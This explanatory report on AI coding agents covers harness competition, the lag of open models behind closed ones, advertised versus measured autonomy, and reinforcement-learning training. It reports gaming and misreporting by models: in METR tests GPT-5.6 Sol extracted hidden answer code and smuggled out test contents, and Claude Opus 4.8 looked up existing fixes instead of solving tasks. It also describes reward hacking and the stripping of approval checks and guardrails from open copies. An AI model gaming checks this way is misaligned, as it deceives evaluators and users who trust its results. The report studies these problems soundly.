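OpenHands began as a copy of Devin, a proprietary agent, but later expanded to support other agents. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) introduced a toolkit for building them, and by mid-2026 OpenHands could run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably.

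OpenCode lasted because it works with models from many suppliers. In April 2026 it had about 135,000 GitHub stars, compared with 100,000 for Google's Gemini CLI and 72,000 for Codex CLI, according to Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). Stars are weak evidence of use. Better evidence comes from *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a case study of a deployment that replaced Claude Code with OpenCode and ran a compressed version of GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

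The study lists GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. The actual saving depends on how heavily the machines are used, since their owner pays for them even when they are idle. The seven-point gap on SWE-bench Pro was measured on the versions of the models tested for the leaderboard, and compression may have made GLM somewhat worse.

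A test can show whether an open *harness* matches a proprietary one only if both run the same model. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) does this for translating whole programs into another programming language. It runs OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.5 and with GPT-5.2, alongside the laboratories' own agents.

### How the leaders responded

The leading companies copy one another's harnesses too. Between April and July 2026, OpenAI adopted Claude Code's names for hooks in Codex. Hooks are commands that run automatically at set points in the loop. OpenAI also added a tool that imports a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. Barbaste and colleagues found that nine of the eleven harnesses they studied use the same file format for "skills", or packaged instructions for particular jobs. Customers can therefore keep more of their setup when they switch.

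Harnesses still affect results. *DAR* (2026) ran open Qwen models from Alibaba under several harnesses on problems that require applying written rules. Claude Code gave the highest accuracy on tax calculations for three of the four models tested with it. On airline rules, the four models scored between 5% and 11% with Claude Code and close to zero with Codex CLI. Weaker models sometimes did as well with a plain prompt and no harness. Because these are not coding tasks, the results are little evidence of which product a programmer should buy, but they show that the same model can perform quite differently under two harnesses with similar features.

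An advantage from a better harness may not stay private for long. Barbaste and colleagues describe a system by Lin and colleagues that improves harnesses automatically. Starting from a bare command line, it produced a harness that reached 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified and also worked with other families of models. Most of the gain came from better tools, memory and the software between the model and the tools. Changes to the written instructions did not help on their own.

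Leading developers have more reason to compete on what outsiders cannot build in a day. One example is a model trained on agent tasks, as OpenAI's o3 was for web research. Others are administrative controls, add-on stores and integration with customers' accounts, which Barbaste and colleagues see as the harness turning from a tool into a platform.

The effect of free copies on launch speed is less clear. A developer that delays a feature loses a larger share of customers when a free copy exists, because outsiders can build the feature themselves. But the copy also shortens the time that a launch stays exclusive, which makes being first less valuable.

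Some companies gave their harnesses away, as OpenAI did with Codex CLI and Google with Gemini CLI. A free harness can still bring in revenue by sending paid requests to its owner's model, but competitors can use the code too. For example, Alibaba's Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI's code, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026).

### How far behind open models are

The four-month lag cited earlier comes from an Epoch AI study covering January to May 2026. Epoch combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no available model was significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later.

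The four-month estimate uses a generous rule that counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the older model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by this measure open models had not been catching up.

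The estimate probably understates the full gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The estimate also leaves out some of the best closed models, which laboratories have not released. The index also doesn't measure the finished product, including how well the harness recovers from errors or what it may do without permission.

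The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow cybersecurity tasks. On longer exercises, in which an agent works through a simulated network, it matched only a closed model from the previous November. The seven-month lag on these longer exercises may be more relevant to products sold for long unattended runs.

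A customer may not need the best model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. In 2024, Yang and colleagues had found that the open models they tried were too weak to run SWE-agent well.

### Safeguards in an open harness

Developers who want to copy an agent quickly can leave out its safeguards, and a benchmark score won't show that they are missing. Mini-SWE-agent limits only the cost and the number of steps. Codex CLI, by contrast, has rules about which commands may run, a model that reviews approval requests, and separate sandboxes for three operating systems.

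But Codex CLI is open source too, and Barbaste and colleagues list its safety design as the most elaborate of the eleven. OpenHands was already running every session in a sandbox in 2024, although the agent could change any files the user shared with it. An open-source agent can have strict defaults, but anyone can loosen them, for example by deleting the function that asks for permission, and distribute the result.

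Removing a copy's approval checks can do more or less harm depending on its model. When someone removes them from a harness-only copy, the model may still refuse a harmful request, and the company that sells access to the model can close the account. An open-model copy has no such supplier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the model's own guardrails. The developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

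Open code makes outside research possible. Rombaut had to leave Claude Code out of his comparison of 13 coding agents because Anthropic had not published its source, and Barbaste and colleagues relied on a circulating snapshot. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) could compare a research prototype with Codex CLI and OpenCode because their code was public. Researchers can check whether a permission rule works as described, or change it and measure the effect, as Yang and colleagues did with search and editing. Users may still install a version that no one has checked.

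The sharper dispute is about open models. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

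Epoch's researchers showed in October how little time there can be to react. They used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working one-click attacks for about $1,000 each. Closed models can probably do this too, since CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the strongest American ones significantly more capable at cybersecurity than GLM-5.2. Their sellers, though, can at least watch for such use and block it.

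## Advertised autonomy and measured autonomy

When competing agents offer nearly the same features, their sellers need another way to distinguish them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began advertising how many hours a new model could work unattended, and the figure rose from seven hours to more than thirty in about four months. In ordinary use, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds at a time. Both figures can be accurate because the advertised runs are exceptional, and an ordinary request may be for a one-line fix.

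### The advertised runs

| Published | Model or project | Advertised run | Result | Agents | Human help | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | Refactor of an open-source project | Not stated | None mentioned | None known |
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | Over 7 hours | Not stated | Not stated | None mentioned | None known |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 30 hours | Chat app of about 11,000 lines | Not stated | "Minimal oversight" | None known |
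| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Over 24 hours | Not stated | Not stated | None mentioned | None known |
| January 2026 | Cursor's web browser | Close to a week | Over a million lines | Hundreds | None during the run, by press accounts | Public code; an outside programmer tried it |
| July 2026 | Bun port | 11 days | Over a million lines | About 64 | An expert monitored it on most days | An outside programmer confirmed it was in use |

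Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes the seven-hour run in one sentence. Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, had the model refactor an open-source project, that is, reorganise its code without changing what the program did. In a testimonial on Anthropic's website, Rakuten's manager for AI put the time at "nearly seven hours".

In *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), OpenAI claimed that GPT-5-Codex could work on its own for more than seven hours. In *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), it claimed more than 24 hours for a later model. Both figures came from OpenAI's own tests, and the company did not name the tasks. The Decoder noted that the 24-hour claim resembled Anthropic's recent statements about Sonnet 4.5.

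Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* does not name a task, but the press reported one. According to Slashdot's *New Claude Model Runs 30-Hour Marathon To Create 11,000-Line Slack Clone*, which summarises a report in The Verge, the model wrote an 11,000-line chat program in 30 hours and stopped when it had finished. That is an average of about six lines a minute. A language model can write six lines in seconds, so it probably spent most of the time planning, testing, rewriting or waiting. Fortune (2025) relayed Anthropic's description of "minimal oversight", a phrase that leaves the overseer's role unclear.

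A long run can also be a sign that an agent is stuck. In Answer.AI's trial, Devin spent days on impossible approaches, so a ranking by running time alone would put it ahead of every model advertised in 2025.

### Projects that took days

The 2026 projects used many agents at once, and their makers disclosed much more about them. In Cursor's experiment, planner agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete (Willison, 2026). Cursor reported that the agents ran for "close to a week", but Fortune (2026) described the run as a full week "without any human intervention".

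Cursor published the browser's code, and Willison tried the browser before interviewing its engineer for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). The line count measures how much code the agents wrote, not how well the browser works. In another experiment, agents worked unattended for more than three weeks to move Cursor's own product from one interface library to another. The result passed the automated checks, but Cursor said it still needed careful review.

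Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and Claude Code depends on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator had Claude translate it from Zig to Rust, a language that catches many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports a cost of roughly $165,000. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the original had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to rewrite it.

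The agents had a lot of help. Sumner prepared with Claude for about three hours before any of them wrote code. According to a passage that Willison quotes, he spent most of the 11 days reading the outputs for bugs and having Claude change the loop to fix them. Bun also started with a more complete definition of success than most projects have, because its large set of tests was written in a third language, TypeScript, and could also check the new version.

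If all 64 agents ran continuously for the 11 days, they used 704 agent-days, or almost two years of running time. The project could therefore have lasted 11 days without any single agent working for that long. Willison later found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer, which confirms that Anthropic was shipping the new version to customers. Anthropic also scheduled Sumner to explain at one of its own events how he had done the project with Claude Code.

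### Running time, human time and success rate

Suppose a skilled person needs three hours to move a shop's orders to a new database. One agent does the job in 20 minutes. Another takes 26 hours because it keeps undoing its mistakes and waiting for slow tests. Both have done three hours of human work, but the slower one's running time sounds more impressive. Even if it fails four times out of five, its seller can truthfully advertise a run of more than 24 hours based on one success.

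METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares how often a model completes tasks with how long those tasks take people. OpenAI had advertised that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could work for more than 24 hours. METR found a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model had an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person that long. The chance was 80% for tasks that would take a person about 30 minutes.

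To get these figures, METR gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and AI research. It had estimated how long each takes a person, in most cases by paying contractors to do it. It then fitted a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success and *b* sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. With *h* at 162 minutes, an 80% horizon of 30 minutes implies that *b* is about 0.82. The chance of success is then 95% on a five-minute task, 29% on an eight-hour task and 14% on a 24-hour task. These are rough figures, because METR's 95% confidence interval for *h* runs from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

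The horizon probably overstates how well agents do everyday work. METR reports that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. The harness also affects the measured horizon. In a preliminary test on a slightly different set of tasks, the model's horizon appeared to drop below an hour with OpenAI's own Codex harness, which METR suspects suits other kinds of work.

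### Why the 2026 readings became unreliable

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model still fails enough tasks. By November 2025 few such tasks remained. METR combined the best result from any agent on each task into one imaginary agent, and even that agent's horizon was only about 10 hours. Longer tasks are hard to add because someone has to spend days doing each one to establish how long it takes a human. In May 2026 METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

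A second problem is cheating, which METR (2026) detected at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR could treat these attempts in three ways, and each gave a different time horizon for the model.

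| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

As a simplified example of why the gap is so large, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards those five attempts. The last two rates are above 50%, so they push the estimated horizon towards longer tasks, where there is little data to constrain the estimate. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it had no results left for several of its most informative long tasks.

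Counting cheating as success raised Sol's time horizon more than 23-fold. Seven months earlier, it had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's by only 42%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR does not consider any of the three Sol values robust, but it judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The lowest of the three values was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

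OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, and it shared some of the benchmark results behind METR's judgment. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The cheating matters to anyone who leaves an agent working overnight, since the tests may pass only because the agent found a way around them.

### How long Claude Code runs in practice

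Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, through which customers run their own agents. The researchers had whole sessions from Claude Code, so they could time its work. They also had 998,481 separate tool calls from the API, made by many kinds of business, but could not join these into sessions.

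In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who makes 50 requests a day would see a turn that long about once a working month.

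The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of users changed, since the number of new users doubled by mid-February, and that people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. But the data on approvals cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached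 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day, and these heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

Claude Code also stopped by itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

In the API data, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for minimal ones (87%). Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower.

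### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on the gap between the longest turns in Claude Code, at about 42 minutes, and METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, since the first is how long the agent runs and the second is how long the task would take a person. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, which is shorter than the longest Claude Code turns.

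Another reason is that the longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users were gradually making more use of abilities the models already had. Later data show, however, that a new model can produce a temporary jump. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used records from companies that connect Claude Code to Jellyfish's analytics software. In spring 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length for the new Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within the range of the older Opus 4.6.

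Jellyfish put the median length of all turns at one minute and the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes. The 94-minute figure is about twice Anthropic's, but it includes idle time. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish, and another just looked for updates every ten minutes. The median is less informative than it seems, because Jellyfish's formula counts even the shortest turn as one minute.

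Anthropic's best evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released better models during those months, so its engineers may have intervened less because less went wrong. That would mean there was no gap between the autonomy Claude Code could handle and the autonomy it was given.

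Users may also be right to limit an agent's autonomy. Suppose a programmer could do a task herself in five hours, and an agent has a 50% chance of doing it correctly. Checking the result takes her an hour. If the agent fails, she discards its work and spends the five hours anyway, so delegating takes her 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours on average and saves her time. If each failure also takes three hours to clean up, the average rises to five hours and she saves nothing. She may do better to step in after ten minutes, when the agent first goes wrong.

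People have still made most of the larger decisions in usage since then. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about five actions for novices at a task and twelve for experts, so the people who delegated most were also the best able to notice a mistake.

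Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, which many useful sessions never produce. Claude's own reading of the transcripts was that over 90% of these sessions succeeded at least partly. Users who can't tell which figure is closer to the truth have good reason to keep checking the agent's work.

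Both Anthropic studies measured only interactive sessions in Claude Code. According to the later study, non-interactive use, in which a script or another program starts the agent, makes up a substantial share of activity. Some of the longest unattended runs are probably non-interactive. If so, people already allow agents more autonomy than these figures show, and the overhang is smaller.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, since customers who pay by usage spend more when their agents run longer. Its February study also advises policymakers against requiring human approval for every action. Even so, Anthropic published the 45-second median, which makes its 30-hour advertisement look unrepresentative. A proper test for an overhang would randomly assign similar tasks to supervised and unsupervised agents and compare the results. Usage records cannot replace this experiment because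 users choose which tasks to leave unsupervised.

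## Training models for long tasks

Users supervise agents partly because long jobs often go wrong. To sell agents that run unattended for longer, developers need models that make fewer mistakes per step or correct more of them. They train such models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises whole jobs in a simulated workplace and software scores the results.

### Compounding error

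If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the job, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it does so 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

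*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

For a success rate of one half, the task length *H* is about 69 steps when per-step accuracy is 99% and 693 steps when it is 99.9%. On a test of single steps, the better model would lead by less than one percentage point, and few buyers would notice. But it can complete tasks about ten times as long, a difference worth advertising. Developers that compete on running time therefore have a reason to keep paying for accuracy after scores on short tests have stopped improving much.

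The formula doesn't account for agents correcting their own mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of them has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it also completes 100 steps 90% of the time. Training a model to check its work can therefore help as much as making it ten times more accurate.

The formula also assumes that one mistake does not make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as the words arrived. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly every model got the first step right. But the best of the open models in this test, answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of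 their own, including the larger models. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem. Keeping a running total is very different from office work, but the experiment shows that a model can have all the instructions and knowledge a task requires and still fail because the task is long.

It is harder to tell how well agents recover in realistic work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data on time horizons roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, which suggested that agents recover poorly. He changed his mind the following February in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a new analysis in which the risk falls as a task proceeds.

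Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this conclusion does not follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. For example, if half the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour of human work and the other half carry a 50% risk, the agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The risk appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, although it is constant within each task. Zhao looked instead at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. No model showed a clear fall in risk, but the method rests on assumptions that cannot be verified with METR's data.

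Transcripts provide more direct evidence that models can recover from mistakes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared about 30 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with a similar number by a later model, and found the later one much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the same action. Recovery is still unreliable. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed, and those runs rarely recovered. The survey treats the compounding formula as a useful baseline, though real agents can do better or worse than it predicts.

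### Agentic reinforcement learning

A language model first learns by predicting text, which gives it little practice at deciding what to do after a command fails. Agentic reinforcement learning provides that practice. The invoicing program from the earlier example, which printed "?" instead of "Ł", could be one training task.

1. The developer prepares an environment, in this case a virtual machine with the program as it was before anyone fixed the fault. The model gets the customer's complaint and the tools that a real agent would have, but it cannot see the tests that will judge its work.
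2. The model makes several attempts, say eight, each on a fresh copy. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A grader runs the hidden tests and gives each attempt a score of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. For work without such tests, another language model can mark the result against a list of criteria.
4. The training software adjusts the model's weights so that choices made in the better attempts become more likely and choices made in the worse ones less likely. The model then moves on to another task.

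The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same task. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, use a common formula for this "group-relative advantage":

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

Here *r* is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. In practice, developers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. With two passes in eight attempts, μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

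| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect, while a group that all passes or all fails teaches the model nothing about how to succeed.

Cursor, which sells a coding agent, leaves out the division by σ because it can magnify trivial differences between attempts, as its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains. Cursor scores attempts on matters such as length as well as on whether they pass. If all eight attempts pass, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because they are slightly long, σ is only 0.005. Dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as when half the attempts fail outright. Without the division, the advantages are a negligible ±0.005.

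### Why long tasks cost more to train on

A model in training can learn from an attempt at a task only after the attempt has been finished and scored. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that one long attempt can take minutes and hundreds of tool calls, and that methods needing many attempts per task become impractical without special scheduling. Cursor keeps its machines busy by updating the model while attempts are still running, so an attempt can end with a slightly newer version of the model than it began with.

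Models also pass longer tasks less often. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 92% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. With 64 attempts, it has a 47% chance of passing at least once, but the attempts cost eight times as much. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for an Epoch AI newsletter, heard that buyers want tasks the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer therefore cannot start with week-long projects. It needs tasks at every level of difficulty, so that some are always only a little harder than what the model can already do.

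Even a pass does not show which actions helped. If an agent makes 300 tool calls, including 40 useless searches, a single score at the end reinforces the searches as much as the edit that solved the task. Scoring each step would be more informative, but Chen and colleagues point out that an influential experiment on mathematics needed 800,000 human judgments of single steps. Researchers are trying to get similar detail without human judgments, for example by assigning credit to segments of an attempt.

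The gains from this work vary widely. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised a small open model from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, using about 6,000 training examples. Le and colleagues, working with another small model, estimated gains of less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. They trained on recorded attempts at only 183 tasks, which may account for some of the difference. In their tests, scores differed by 7.1 points between the best and worst of four harnesses, far more than between any versions of the model.

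### Compaction, memory and subagents

When a long job fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), compaction replaces the older text with a summary. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to work across several context windows this way, and advertised it with a run of more than 24 hours.

Cursor says that during training, Composer 2 writes summaries of its own progress, sometimes several in one attempt, and the final score applies to the summaries as well as the actions. If a summary omits the name of a failing test, the attempt is more likely to fail, and training makes such summaries less common. Cursor says this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than asking a model for a summary with a separate prompt.

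The training teaches a model to keep only information that affects the score. A grader that checked only whether Summer Yue's inbox was tidy would have given full marks to the summary that dropped her instruction to wait. To train a model to preserve such instructions, a developer has to build tasks in which breaking them lowers the score.

Agents usually keep their memory in files outside the context window. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source harness that saves histories, notes, reusable skills and descriptions of subagents from one attempt to the next. They report that it raised a score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark from 30% to 95.5%. This result comes from the harness's own developers, some of whom work at Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing for reinforcement learning.

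Subagents can save space in the main agent's context. If five subagents each read 60,000 tokens of code and return a 1,000-token answer, they add 5,000 tokens to that context instead of 300,000. The customer still pays for all the reading, and the main agent has no record of anything the subagents left out of their answers. At launch, OpenAI presented the Codex app as a command centre for agents working in parallel, but it has not published how it trains its models to work this way.

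### Spending on simulated workplaces

Developers' demand for practice tasks has created a market. Its customers can buy an imitation of Airbnb where an agent must find the cheapest flat for certain dates, or a copy of Excel where it must build a pivot table. Barber and Denain collected these prices, mostly from people in the trade:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
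| Replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a product like Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments, estimates that an AI lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains a model on. A lab can therefore waste more on computing for a bad task than it paid for the task.

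Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reported that Mechanize was offering engineers salaries of up to $500,000 and was said to be working with Anthropic. Surge, which made $1.2 billion in revenue from labelling data the previous year, set up a separate organisation to build RL environments. Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training* reports that Mercor, another data supplier, has since moved to buy the environment maker Deeptune.

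Total spending is much less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use suppliers and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even if Anthropic spends $90 million a year, fivefold growth would bring the total to $450 million, less than half the amount reportedly discussed. Wing's estimate leaves out environments that Anthropic builds itself, and Barber and Denain heard that laboratories were doing more of this work in-house. Both figures are small compared with spending on computing. OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

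*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in training data from question-and-answer pairs to records of whole sequences of actions, and a shift in testing from judging answers to checking whether a job is finished. SWE-bench Verified became a standard score in announcements of leading models. Cursor introduced Composer 2 with results from three coding-agent benchmarks and no general knowledge test.

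Some developers also train a model for one harness. Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness its customers use, with equivalent tools, so that training would resemble real use. This suits the model to that harness, but the skill may not carry over to others. Le and colleagues found no clear improvement when they moved their trained models to an unfamiliar harness. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, treats overfitting to one harness as a problem and describes varying the harness during training. A company that sells the model and harness together has less reason to train across several harnesses.

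### Competition, or methods that worked

This spending does not show that rivalry caused the change, because reinforcement learning on agent tasks was beginning to produce results and a laboratory without competitors would also have spent more on it. The order of events fits this simpler explanation. Mathematics and code came first, since software could easily check the answers, and office work followed as suppliers learned to build graders for it. Researchers with no agent to sell also took up the methods, and Chen and colleagues found 130 papers on reinforcement learning for long tasks.

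The founder of a company that builds training environments told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories tend to prefer the simpler method of having a model imitate recorded examples of good work. Those laboratories face at least as much competitive pressure as the leaders, but large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. A laboratory's choice of method therefore seems to depend on what it can run as well as on how much it wants to catch up.

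Competition is easier to see in how laboratories obtain training environments. They build environments in-house partly to keep their training priorities secret, and an exclusive deal with a supplier costs four or five times as much as a shared one. This premium is weaker evidence of competition than it looks, because a supplier that could sell the same task to five laboratories would need to charge about that much to replace the lost sales. Still, a buyer has little reason to pay the premium unless it values keeping the task from rivals.

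Commercial demand also affects which jobs models practise. The founder of a company that builds training environments expected training on office work to grow quickly because laboratories concentrate on tasks that are valuable and easy to measure. Rivalry probably explains the secrecy and part of the choice of tasks better than it explains the shift to reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have tested how much competition sped up that shift.

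### Reward hacking and acting beyond the request

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The group-relative formula does not prevent this. If one of the two passing attempts at the invoice task was genuine and the other only satisfied the grader, both get +1.73. If a task is so hard that shortcuts succeed more often than honest work, continued training will favour the shortcuts.

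Barber and Denain's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, and that graders need many rounds of correction. They also thought models had become better behaved over the previous year. METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same harness, which suggests that the improvement was not steady.

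A June 2026 study by Cursor measured how often models solved tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, by finding an existing fix instead of working one out. According to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 in its "Max" setting did this in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked the sources of those fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

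By those figures, the model looked up fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell only 14 points when it no longer could. If the change affected only those tasks, the model could have solved about three-quarters of them without looking up the fixes. A model that often takes shortcuts may therefore still have the skill to solve the tasks, but its score no longer measures that skill. Cursor competes with Anthropic's coding agent, though it reported a similar drop for its own Composer 2.5.

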